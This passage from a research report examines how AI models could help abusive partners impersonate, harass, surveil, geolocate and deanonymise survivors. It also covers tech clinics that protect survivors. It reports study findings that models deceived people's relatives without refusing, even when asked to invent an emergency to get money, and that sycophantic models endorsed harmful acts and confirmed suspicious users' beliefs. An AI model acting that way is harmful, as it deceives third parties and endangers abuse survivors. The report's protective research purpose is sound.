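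The filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them, for example through a search tool. This weakness matters a great deal for partner abuse. In the shared-laptop example, the abuser already has his partner's messages and gives the model everything it needs, so filtering the training data could not have prevented the misuse.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning.

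Filtering a model's training data works best against skills that depend on specialist text. Knowledge about biological weapons is rare and technical, and a model needs little of it to write a letter or a program. Hacking overlaps with programming, but it has its own literature, which a filter can find. Persuasion, insults and threats are spread across novels, film scripts, advice columns, court judgments and millions of online arguments. A filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove much of the text from which a model learns how people talk to each other.

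Developers also wouldn't want to remove these abilities, because they have too many good uses. A model that can write a sincere apology can write a manipulative one, since the difference is in what the sender did and wants. Under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT should not be abusive towards people unless a user explicitly asks for that, which leaves room for fiction and jokes. An abusive message may contain no hostile words. "I hope you had a nice time at your sister's" is friendly from a colleague, but frightening from a man the recipient hadn't told about the visit.

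McGlynn and colleagues criticise xAI because its public documents on Grok do not specify any filtering of training data for harassment, grooming or similar behaviour. The complaint about openness is fair, but for the reasons above, even a thorough filter would probably leave Grok able to write a threatening message. The same would be true of a model that people can download.

Filtering training data could do more about narrow technical material, such as pages that sell stalkerware or explain how to hide a tracker, because a developer could leave it out with little effect on most of the model's writing. The benefit would be small while search engines still lead to the same pages, and an abuser could give one of those pages to the model to read. A model that knew nothing about stalkerware also could not help a survivor look for it.

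## Experiments on impersonation, fabricated messages and harassment

The audits show that many models will write what an abuser asks for, but not whether the result fools or harms anyone. Researchers have tested that for some kinds of message, mostly on people who did not know the supposed sender. In partner abuse, the person who receives the message usually does. An abuser can use false or abusive messages in four ways, each with its own limiting factor:

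- Writing to other people as the survivor, for example to her employer or her sister. If he can sign in to her account, access is all he needs. Without it, he has to sound like her.
- Writing to the survivor as someone else. If he poses as a friend of hers, he has to sound like that friend. If he poses as a stranger, he needs time to keep up the false identity.
- Fabricating a record, such as a chat log to show a court. The obstacle is that her phone or the phone company may show that the conversation never happened.
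- Harassing her in volume. He needs time to write the messages and a way to reach her after she blocks him.

### When the abuser holds the account

When an abuser sends a message from the survivor's own account, it appears under her name and photo, below her earlier messages, so the recipient has little reason to study the wording. Support services hear about account access more than any other method, so a model that can copy the survivor's style adds little in the most common situation.

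People impersonated others in text messages long before they could use language models to do it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites the murders of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl. In both cases, the killer sent text messages as the victim and copied small habits of her writing to mislead the police.

Imitating a person's writing matters more when the abuser has lost access to that person's account, as often happens after a separation, or never had it. He then has to write from a new number or a fake profile, and the reader has to judge who sent the message mainly by its wording.

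### Imitating a particular person's writing

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether models can imitate the writing of ordinary people rather than famous authors. They gave each of six models (three hosted, three with open weights) five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and asked for that text in the person's style. The samples came from 400 people, and each model produced more than 40,000 texts. A program trained to detect whether two texts have the same author then compared each imitation with the person's real writing. The table shows how often it classified the two as having the same author.

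| Type of writing | Hosted models | Open-weight models | Four of the models, given no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Work emails | 96–97% | 96% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 60–66% | 50–65% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 18–21% | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The open-weight models did about as well as the hosted ones except on forum posts, where two of the three did worse. One of the three has 27 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer.

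Imitation explains little of the high figures for news and email. The program matched about 85% of emails to the person even when the models had seen none of that person's writing, presumably because the summary supplied the content and work emails vary little in style. Blog posts are probably closer to how people write to those they know, and the models failed to imitate those about four times in five. Giving them more writing samples barely helped. No human judges read the imitations, so the study can't show whether someone close to the person, such as a sister, would have noticed the difference.

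Newer models did badly on a different test. Gupta and Ishihara gave six models that were available in January 2026 three product reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of something else. An imitation succeeded if a program attributed it to the same writer as the real reviews. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three never succeeded, including DeepSeek 3.2, the only open-weight model tested. The task should have been easier than usual, because Gupta and Ishihara had picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144 and found that consistent writers are easier to imitate.

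Much of Gemini 3 Pro's success came from copying. In each half of the test it reused about 700 whole sentences from the samples, whereas the writers themselves had repeated only 58 from one set of their reviews to another. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that the model was reusing text more than imitating style. That distinction matters less to a friend of the survivor than to a forensic linguist, because the friend may recognise the survivor's favourite phrases and not check the message any further.

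The two studies disagree so sharply partly because programs that measure writing style disagree too. *PersonalBench* (2026) compared several and found almost no correlation between their results. It also found that models write differently for different people without getting close to how those people write. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its main measure scored 0.918 at telling apart texts that a model had written in different people's styles, but only 0.632 at matching those texts to the people's real writing.

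### Judges who know the person

People who know the supposed sender can test an impersonation better than any program. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or a model posing as that person. The models imitated 12 people.

| Chat partner | Chats | Judges believed it was the person |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 71% |
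| Small open-weight model, trained further on the person's messages | 108 | 44% |
| Best hosted model, given sample messages and facts about the person | 96 | 25% |

Even family members were sometimes deceived. The hosted models' messages tended to be recognizable because they were too polished and enthusiastic, while the retrained model sometimes changed the subject abruptly. None of the models refused to deceive people, even when asked to invent an emergency to get money.

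This is the clearest experimental sign that a local model could do something for an abuser better than an ordinary hosted chatbot. The advantage came from the extra training, which anyone can give an open-weight model without a company's knowledge. But the training requires a collection of the person's messages and more technical skill than most abusers seem to have.

The rates may not hold in ordinary life. The judges knew they might be talking to a machine, and they mistook the real person for a machine in 29% of chats. A friend who suspects nothing is easier to fool, but she has more than three minutes and can call the real person to check.

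An abuser can also impersonate someone without AI. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can do this. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, one person chatted with the other two, one of whom was pretending to be the other. The impersonator won 13 of 30 rounds. Then 20 friends and colleagues of the lead author played against a hosted model that drew on ten years of his messages. They chose the model over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the lead author himself in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, chance could explain any of these results.

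The rules barred personal questions that a real friend might use to check someone's identity, such as what one player had given another for a birthday. Such questions give less protection against a former partner, who may know the answers. Closeness between players helped both the impersonators and their opponents. The impersonators won every round in the group with the strongest ties and none in the next two closest groups.

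### Cloned voices

Speech models are separate from language models and can copy a voice from a short recording, which a partner will usually have. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices with a commercial hosted service and ran two tests.

In the first test, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said yes every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. In the second test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They spotted 61% of the clones but also called 33% of the real voices AI-generated. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge.

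The false alarms limit how useful suspicion is. If one in every 100 calls to a survivor were fake and she judged them as these listeners did, she would have a 61% chance of catching the fake one, but she would also doubt about 32 of the 99 real calls.

In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgments from 1,768 listeners on clips from 138 voice systems. Listeners spotted 71% of the fakes, nearly the same as in a 2021 study, but recognized only 64% of the real recordings as real, down from 73%. They detected 66% of fakes from the type of system most common in open-source software, compared with 61% of those from commercial services. A voice clone that an abuser made at home would therefore be only slightly easier to detect than a commercial one.

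Müller and Choong think the growing distrust of real recordings may be a greater threat than the fakes. The real clips may have differed between their two studies, which could explain part of the drop in trust, and the listeners were volunteers playing an online game. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports the opposite, that listeners tended to label clones as human. But if people do distrust recordings more, the defence that the man in Boca Raton tried with text messages will work better with a threatening voicemail too.

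### Whether relatives and friends hear the difference

Those listeners were mostly strangers to the speakers. The evidence on people who know the voice is thin and mixed.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish listeners to judge whether interview clips of Spanish celebrities were real or fake. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which the gap was much wider, about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

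In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021), listeners recognised a professor's cloned voice as fake only 37% of the time on average. Students who knew him well did better, but they worked in IT, were probably more motivated and may have had better hearing, so familiarity may not explain the difference. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites the 37% as a result for people familiar with the professor, although about two-thirds of the largest group did not know his voice.

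Studies that clone the voice of a celebrity or a professor are also a poor guide to how people respond to a clone of their sister's voice. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* is more relevant because it cloned the voices of pairs of friends. The 47 people who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings or about equally trustworthy, while 47 strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, gave an animated character the cloned voice of someone the listeners knew. In the larger of their two studies, with 65 people, listeners often recognised the speaker and remarked on what was different. The character's stiff face may have made them more critical than they would be on the phone.

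Relatives may well be more likely to notice a cloned voice when they are listening for one, but an urgent call is a different situation. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested such calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair received a call in the other's cloned voice, apparently from the other's number, and the researchers found the combination highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work best with a family emergency. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the trusted number may have persuaded people as much as the voice did.

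The only quick defence participants could think of was a code word that a family agrees on in advance. An abusive partner may know any code word chosen during the relationship, so a survivor would need a new one, and he might learn that from the children.

### Fabricated records

There seems to be no experiment on whether a model can produce a chat log that deceives a court or an employer. The nearest evidence suggests that imitating how someone writes is the easier part of such a forgery. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a test in which people ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular person. The imitations failed with people who knew that person but did far better with strangers, and judges and police officers are almost always strangers to the survivor.

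Software might do better than a judge. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to sort texts by source. It correctly identified more than 95% of the reviews that people had written, but it often labelled Gemini 3 Pro's reviews as human. The reviews were about 700 words each, and the program's training had included examples from every model in the test. Messages in the game that Wellyanto and colleagues devised averaged seven words. An examiner with a short log from an unknown model would have much less to work with.

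A language model can make a fabricated message log longer and more natural, but phone records can still expose it. The added risk is therefore greatest when nobody checks those records, for example when an abuser shows the log to the victim's family. Melissa Sims says she was jailed because of fabricated messages, so even police may not check in time.

### False strangers, phishing and volume

An abuser who poses as a stranger has to keep a conversation going but doesn't have to imitate a particular person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment on scams that begin with a false friendship or romance. Participants chatted with both a human and a model, which were following the same instructions. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, a significantly higher share than for the human. The experiment is fairly close to the case of a man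 who contacts his former partner under a false name. A model also wouldn't write in his style, which she might recognise. However, a survivor who has already been stalked may be warier of new contacts than the participants were.

Phishing trials measure a single message instead of a relationship. A phishing email tries to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving up a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which 101 people received one of four kinds of email:

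| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and each of the higher rates could be off by about 20 percentage points either way. The trial shows that AI emails can work about as well as an expert's, but a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. The AI also took much less time to research the targets and write to them.

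The AI had to look up its targets online. Automating that research would help an abusive partner little, because he already knows his victim's bank, her doctor and her manager's name. AI may help him more with the writing if he could not have produced a convincing letter from a bank himself, though he can often get her password without one.

None of these trials shows how people react to a sender they know. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested emails with increasing detail about the recipient's workplace, but none came from a colleague the recipient knew. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise collected ratings, because its researchers had ethical concerns about testing the emails on their intended targets. Similar concerns will probably keep anyone from running the equivalent experiment on survivors.

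Harassment under the abuser's own name needs no deception, so click rates have no bearing on it. The limiting factor is time. A man who types 40 words a minute could write about 160 messages of 15 words in an hour. A model that produced ten words a second could write as many in four minutes. It can also vary every message and respond to what the victim wrote last, which makes the messages harder to ignore than the same insult pasted 160 times, which he could do without a model.

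A survivor can block a number or an account, and the abuser then needs a new one, which a text generator can't supply. James Florence used dozens of accounts. When the abuser can't be blocked, perhaps because the couple share custody of a child, the time it takes to write messages is more likely to limit him. No experiment has measured whether survivors receive more messages from abusers who use a model. Researchers could check this by counting messages per week in case files.

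### Sexual deepfakes

People make sexual deepfakes with image models, not language models, though they can download some of these and run them at home too. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse at some point. That figure includes real images shared without consent. Current and former partners are the most common perpetrators.

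"Nudification" tools can turn an ordinary photo of a survivor into a fake nude image, so an abuser no longer needs a real intimate image or considerable skill at editing photos. This changes less for a partner than for a stranger, since a partner may already have real images.

Generative AI can make it harder to prove who is responsible for abuse. Wyss and colleagues compare what investigators could find in several typical cases before and after generative AI. In one, a man secretly films sex with his partner and publishes the video after she leaves him. The shared flat and his tattoos are visible, so she can show that he made it. A generated video contains no such evidence, and anyone who has seen her photos online could have produced it, so she may be unable to prove who did it even if she is certain.

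These are constructed examples in a position paper, so they show how an investigation could fail but not how often this happens. Wyss and colleagues also note that generating an image leaves new traces on the perpetrator's device and with the company that runs the service. If he runs the image model at home, the only traces are on his device, which investigators usually can't search without other evidence against him.

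### How much a model adds

The clearest measured gain is in keeping up a false identity, where the model did better than a person following the same instructions. The model probably saves the most time in harassment, but that estimate comes from arithmetic, not a trial.

The best model in the experiments passed as someone the recipient knew in 44% of chats. Human impersonators won 43% of their rounds in a game that Wellyanto and colleagues ran. The two tests had different rules, so the similarity between these figures is partly a coincidence, but neither test gives any reason to think that a model would do much better than a partner who knows the survivor well and writes fluently. A model would help him more if he writes poorly or hardly knows the person he wants to imitate.

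## Experiments on reading, tracking and locating a partner

An abuser who surveils his partner first collects data, such as messages, recordings, locations or photos, and then has to work out what it means. To collect it, he needs access to a device or an account, a tracker, or something that the survivor or a person close to her has posted. A language model provides none of these. It mainly changes how he interprets the data, which used to be limited by the hours he was willing to put in.

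The man with the shared laptop already had his partner's messages before he used a language model. If he used an assistant that can operate a phone or an account by itself, the same program could open her messages and summarise them, so collection and interpretation would be harder to separate. He would still be limited by access, because someone would have to give the assistant her phone or sign it in as her. An AI feature in a monitoring app would have the same limit.

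Researchers have tested how well models interpret data such as chats, speech, photographs and anonymous posts. They used public datasets and staged photographs, not data from abusive relationships, so their results don't measure how abusers use models.

### Summarising private messages

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, asked 28 models to summarise 1,800 conversations of six kinds. For each conversation, a model proposed a list of key facts and people settled the doubtful ones. The researchers measured the share of key facts each summary contained and the share of the summary's claims that the conversation did not support. The table compares an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for many home computers, with GPT-5, the strongest hosted model in the test.

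| Conversations | Average length in tokens | Key facts found, home-size model | Key facts found, GPT-5 | Unsupported claims, home-size model | Unsupported claims, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 215 | 71% | 82% | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 42% | 81% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Film and television scripts | 12,868 | 32% | 75% | 10.5% | 2.9% |

Everyday chats most resemble what a partner would read. The home-size model found about seven in ten of the key facts in them, but one in ten of its claims was unsupported. Most models, including GPT-5, were less accurate on these chats than on any other kind of conversation, probably because people who know each other leave a lot unsaid.

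The home-size model did far worse on long conversations than on short ones, while GPT-5's performance fell much less. The longest conversation in the test had 32,000 tokens, and the 8,500 messages on the shared laptop would come to roughly five times that. The scripts average 19 speakers, which makes them harder in that respect than a chat between two sisters. The models date from 2025, and the stronger home models of 2026 may do better. Still, an abuser who gave a year of messages to a model like the home-size one tested would probably miss much of what was in them.

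Errors look more common when counted by summary instead of by claim. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, found unsupported content in 30% of an 8-billion-parameter model's summaries of messenger-style chats and in 83% of a 1-billion-parameter model's. Both figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the checking.

In one example, Pam needs someone to collect balloons for a birthday party, and Robert offers to do it if she texts him the shop's address. One summary wrongly states that Robert agreed to help by providing the address. That error is harmless, but a jealous partner would care a great deal about a similar error over who had suggested meeting for a drink.

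This kind of mistake is common enough that researchers have named it. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which classifies errors in summaries of conversations, lists swapped speakers, events in the wrong order and wording that changes the meaning. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of assistants that answer questions about meetings, adds wrong answers about who said something first and invented reasons for what someone said. An accusing partner tends to ask these same questions about who started it and why.

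### Transcribing recorded speech

An abuser can record speech from phone calls or through home cameras with microphones, which software has to turn into text before a language model can summarise it. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

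Echo, distance and background noise in ordinary rooms make transcription less accurate. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) tested versions of Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download, and found that echo raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points for the largest version and 15 for the smallest. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation systems on 100 recorded sentences. Recording from across a quiet room raised the error rate by less than 3 points for some systems and by 8 to 10 for others. With a television on, the increase ranged from about 3 points to 40.

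A recording of an argument at home probably has more in common with police body-camera audio than with dictation. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) tested an open speech recogniser on body-camera audio in which people moved about and talked over each other, and measured an error rate of 32%. The sample had only 484 words, so the true rate could be quite different. The software dropped 46 of those words, nearly one in ten. If it drops the word "not", the transcript can show a woman saying she was going to leave when she said she was not.

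Speech recognisers can also produce words that nobody spoke. *FFASR* (2026) notes that Whisper-family systems do this when a recording is poor or silent. *SAUCE* (2026) tested summaries of personal phone calls and found that transcription errors made the summaries less accurate, and that some included details that never came up in the call. Two summaries of the same call differ on whether a man named Ernesto had bought a car or was only planning to.

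### A month of messages

A rough calculation shows both what a model saves an abuser and what it costs the survivor. It rests on these assumptions, none of them measured:

- **Volume:** she sends and receives 6,000 messages a month.
- **Reading speed:** he needs five seconds for each message.
- **Messages he would object to:** there are ten, such as a plan to see a friend he dislikes.
- **Correct flags:** a model marks eight of those ten as suspicious.
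- **False flags:** it also marks 1% of the innocent messages.

Reading every message himself would take the abuser eight hours and twenty minutes. Reading only the 68 messages the model marked takes less than six minutes. About 60 of the 68 are false alarms, enough for two false accusations a day. The model classifies 99% of innocent messages correctly, but most of its alarms are false because nearly all the messages are innocent. If it wrongly marked only one innocent message in a thousand, he would still get six false alarms alongside the eight correct ones.

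The 1% is a guess, but research on summaries suggests that it is plausible. If the 6,000 messages formed 300 short chats, and a home model made mistakes as often as the 8-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues tested, 90 of its summaries would contain something the chats didn't support. Most of these mistakes would presumably be as trivial as the balloons, and a newer model would make fewer.

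He could check each flag by reading the messages around it, which would still take him far less time than reading everything, but he might not accept an innocent explanation. The correct flags may also be more dangerous to her than the false ones. One of the eight could be a message asking her sister whether she can stay for a few weeks.

### When a model agrees with a suspicious user

An office would probably switch off software that raised 60 false alarms a month. A suspicious partner may leave it on, because each alarm fits what he already believes and the survivor has to answer for it, as jessmaeve had to answer for ChatGPT's readings of her calls. The survivor may give him her password to end the argument, and the model's mistake will then have led to him reading more of her messages.

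Model responses also tend to favor the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute and other users judged that they were. On average, responses from the 11 models tested cleared the poster of fault in 51% of these cases. For a separate set of statements describing harmful or deceptive acts, the responses endorsed the act 47% of the time. The tested models included open-weight ones from several developers.

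Cheng and colleagues then measured how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, which the researchers had adjusted to approve of some participants' behaviour but not others'. Those who received approval rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also thought the answers were better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The approving model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

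The researchers deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts and asked people shortly after the chat what they would do, so the experiment can't show that a model makes anyone abusive. The model's approval may affect an abuser less than it affected these participants, because he is already certain he is right, or more, because he is looking for outside confirmation.

A model could give a man worse answers if he states a belief in his question, as when he asks whether his wife's messages prove that she is lying. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief in the question.

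Developers are trying to make models less agreeable, which could harm survivors. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents one such training method, warns that a model can overcorrect and criticise people who did nothing wrong. A survivor who has been told for years that everything is her fault could ask such a model for advice and be blamed again. Even a well-judged fix would not change copies that people have already downloaded.

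### Inferring personal traits

Models can also guess facts about a person from text. *Beyond PII* (2025) summarises research in which models inferred people's location, age, income and sex from their writing. In Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), models inferred the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina from names with up to 84.7% accuracy, and the religious sect of Lebanese voters with 64.3%. Small models trained on the larger models' answers could do the American task on a local machine and still beat the older statistical method, which scored 68.2%.

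Most of this is of little use to a partner, who already knows her age and income. He is more likely to want to know whether she is unhappy, seeing someone or about to leave. Answering these questions means guessing at her state of mind, and a model's success at guessing ethnicity from a surname is no evidence that it can do that.

Models may make confident mistakes when they judge people by their writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on texts whose writers did not fit the usual link between age and formal style. The models misjudged the writers' ages, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. A model could similarly misread a woman who has started writing more carefully because she suspects that her husband reads her messages.

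### Working out where a photograph was taken

Guessing a location from a photograph becomes useful to an abuser when he can no longer track his partner directly. Researchers have tested how well models do this with several kinds of pictures.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photographs, including one designed to resemble social media posts. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) used street-level pictures of 109 places in 30 cities. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used 500 photographs taken in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. It counted a guess as correct if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the distance at which Californian law treats a location as precise.

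| Photographs | Counted as correct | Best hosted model | Best or only home-size open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images like social media posts | Within 1 km | 61% | 31% |
| Varied outdoor photos from Flickr | Within 1 km | 19% | 7% |
| City streets | Within 1 km | About 65% | About 31% |
| Selfies and homes in California | Within 564 m | 20% | Not tested |

The figures for city streets are estimates. Zhang and Wang report separate results for places that were easy and hard for the models, and the table shows the average of the two, weighted by the number of places in each group.

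Accuracy depends heavily on what the picture shows. About 85% of the images in the set that resembled social media posts contained text, which may be as helpful as a shop sign. The home-size model was correct 7.9% of the time on streets classed as hard and 64.3% of the time on easy ones. This gap is partly built in, because Zhang and Wang sorted the places by how well their models had done on them. They also chose only dense, walkable parts of cities that tourists visit, so the results provide little evidence about suburbs or villages.

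Photographs of private homes are even harder to locate. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 11.6% accuracy across all photographs, against 6% for 268 people without special training. Accuracy was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of private homes than for portraits and selfies taken elsewhere, and about another 3 points lower when the picture showed both a home and a person. The better of two open-weight models from Meta, which is much too large for a home graphics card, scored 7.5%, barely more than the untrained people.

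A photograph seldom reveals an exact address, but it can reveal the right city. In one test on Californian photographs, the most accurate hosted models typically missed by four or five kilometres when they gave an answer, while people typically missed by 37. The smallest typical error for a model that answered most of the time was 4.35 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 59 square kilometres, compared with about 4,300 for a radius of 37 kilometres. Less capable tools can also narrow the search area. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that a specialised location model placed 37% of the same photographs within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and 90% within 200.

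Models also tend to agree with the user when locating photographs. Zhang and Wang gave the models a true but vague hint, that the photographer had been near a named place. The home-size model gave that place as its answer 42% of the time. They also asked whether a photograph came from within 150 metres of a named place. The home-size model accepted 19% of the false claims, each time with a stated confidence of 80% or more, and rejected more than half of the true ones. A man who asks whether a picture was taken near his former partner's new boyfriend's flat could easily get a confident but unreliable yes.

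### Linking anonymous accounts to a person

Some survivors write about their situation under a false name, for example in a support forum. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether hosted models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the names and other direct identifiers. A model with web search then correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and misidentified 25. It gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

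They also tested the reverse, finding a known person's anonymous account, which is closer to what a stalker would want. Among about 89,000 accounts, the best version found 45% of the correct matches, with one guess in a hundred wrong. An older method, which compared lists of features such as employers and cities, found 0.1% at the same precision.

These users were probably easier to identify than most people because they were not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues also argue that the models rely on the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly make the work cheaper. That saving is greatest for someone identifying thousands of people, while an abuser usually has one target.

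An abuser knows far more about his partner than her LinkedIn profile shows. He would probably recognise her post about a particular argument, so the difficult part is finding it among thousands of others. The experiments did not test searchers with this kind of knowledge. They also do not show what a model running on a home computer could do, because their models ran on companies' servers.

### After a survivor has left

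Location inference matters most for a survivor who has fled. She may have replaced her phone, changed her accounts and told only a few people where she lives, so her former partner has to rely on public information. The typical error of four or five kilometres is small enough to identify the city she moved to. The tests used one photograph at a time, so they probably understate the risk to someone who has posted many.

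Posting little makes a person's accounts much harder to link. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of film fans on Reddit into two profiles for each person and asked models to match them. With the method set so that 90% of its matches would be correct, it matched 3.1% of people whose two profiles had only one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. The pattern probably also holds for details that a survivor would worry about, such as a job, a dog's breed or a child's sport.

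The closest comparable test with pictures used photographs that Luo and colleagues took inside and around homes, and models located few of them precisely. A model has little to use when someone posts one indoor picture a year. If she posts nothing, it has only what other people publish about her. A school newsletter, a football club's page or a cousin's holiday album can still show where she is, and she may not know the picture exists.

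Mistakes about a survivor's location are dangerous too. If a model confidently names the wrong street, the survivor is safer for a while, but a man who may be violent could turn up at a stranger's door.

A local model helps an abuser less with locating a survivor than with reading her messages, because hosted models guess locations about twice as accurately. Some hosted models decline to guess. In the test by Luo and colleagues, several gave a usable address for fewer than a quarter of the photographs, while others answered for about four in five. An abuser refused by one company's chatbot could therefore try another's.

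## Evaluations of tech clinics and of advice to survivors

A local model can summarise a survivor's messages, but an abuser may still have access to them. At a tech clinic, trained advisers check a survivor's devices and accounts for such access and plan changes with her to end it. Evaluations have recorded what clinics find, but provide very little evidence on whether clients are safer a few months later. Researchers have looked more closely at the advice survivors can get outside clinics, from search engines, forums and chatbots, and much of that advice doesn't mention the danger of acting too quickly.

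### A visit to a tech clinic

The best-described method comes from New York, where Havron, Freed and colleagues developed it with the mayor's office that runs the city's Family Justice Centers and revised it after 14 focus groups with social workers, lawyers, police officers and other professionals. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019) describes a typical client, Carol, a composite of several real clients. Her former husband put monitoring software on one of her devices, locked her out of the email account that held her business contacts, and bought two of the five devices she now has. They are fighting over custody, and the children live with him part of the time.

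For someone like Carol, a visit goes roughly like this:

1. **Referral.** Her case manager, who knows the history of the abuse, books the appointment. The case manager also passes on any later messages, so the advisers never need Carol's name or phone number.
2. **Her account.** An adviser asks what worries her most and lets her lead. A questionnaire helps the adviser remember what she leaves out, such as who pays for the phone plan and whether the children take their devices on visits. The adviser also draws a map of her devices, accounts and family members, which would show that a tablet he bought is in her home.
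3. **The check.** A scanner lists the apps on her phone and flags any that abusers are known to use. She and the adviser then go through her account settings by hand, looking for devices she doesn't recognise.
4. **Safety planning.** The adviser explains what turned up and how it could have happened. Carol and her case manager then work out how her former husband might react to each possible change.
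5. **Agreed changes.** She decides what to change and when, and may well leave with everything exactly as it was.
6. **Follow-up.** The advisers research whatever they couldn't explain and report back through the case manager. She can also come for a second visit.

The advisers offer options and avoid instructions, for example by telling a client that she could change her password, not that she should (Freed, Havron and colleagues, 2019, *Is my phone hacked?*). They also warned clients that taking a printed guide home might reveal the visit to an abuser. The clinic's notes carry some risk too, because an abuser's lawyers might demand them in court.

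### When the obvious fix is the wrong one

An abuser notices when he loses access, because messages stop arriving or the password no longer works, and he may turn to violence to regain control. A paralegal told Havron and colleagues that in some cases "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on". A woman who plans to leave on Friday, for instance, may be safer if he sees nothing unusual on her phone until then.

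Cutting off an abuser's access can also destroy evidence of it. Resetting a phone removes the monitoring app, and the abuser may delete evidence himself once he realises the survivor has noticed. The New York advisers therefore suggested that clients photograph anything suspicious before changing it. Family courts there accepted such photographs at the time, and several clients planned to use them.

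*Digitale (Ex-)Partnerschaftsgewalt*, Frauenhauskoordinierung's final report (March 2026) on a German project that gave women's shelters technical advice, describes evidence as a large gap in the service. The project had left evidence to the police, but it became clear that securing a device could accidentally delete evidence. Police do not always help. Alina Zachar, who works on a similar service in Vienna, points out in the same report that nobody expects a burglary victim to take the fingerprints herself.

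Precautions also have drawbacks. One of the German advisers, Isa Schaller, recalls telling a child in a shelter to stop using a phone and a tablet, including the games on them, because there was neither time to secure them nor money to replace them. Shelters can also put a new resident's phone in a sleeve that blocks its signal. This hides her location but cuts her off from friends and family, as her partner may have done.

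### What the New York clinic found

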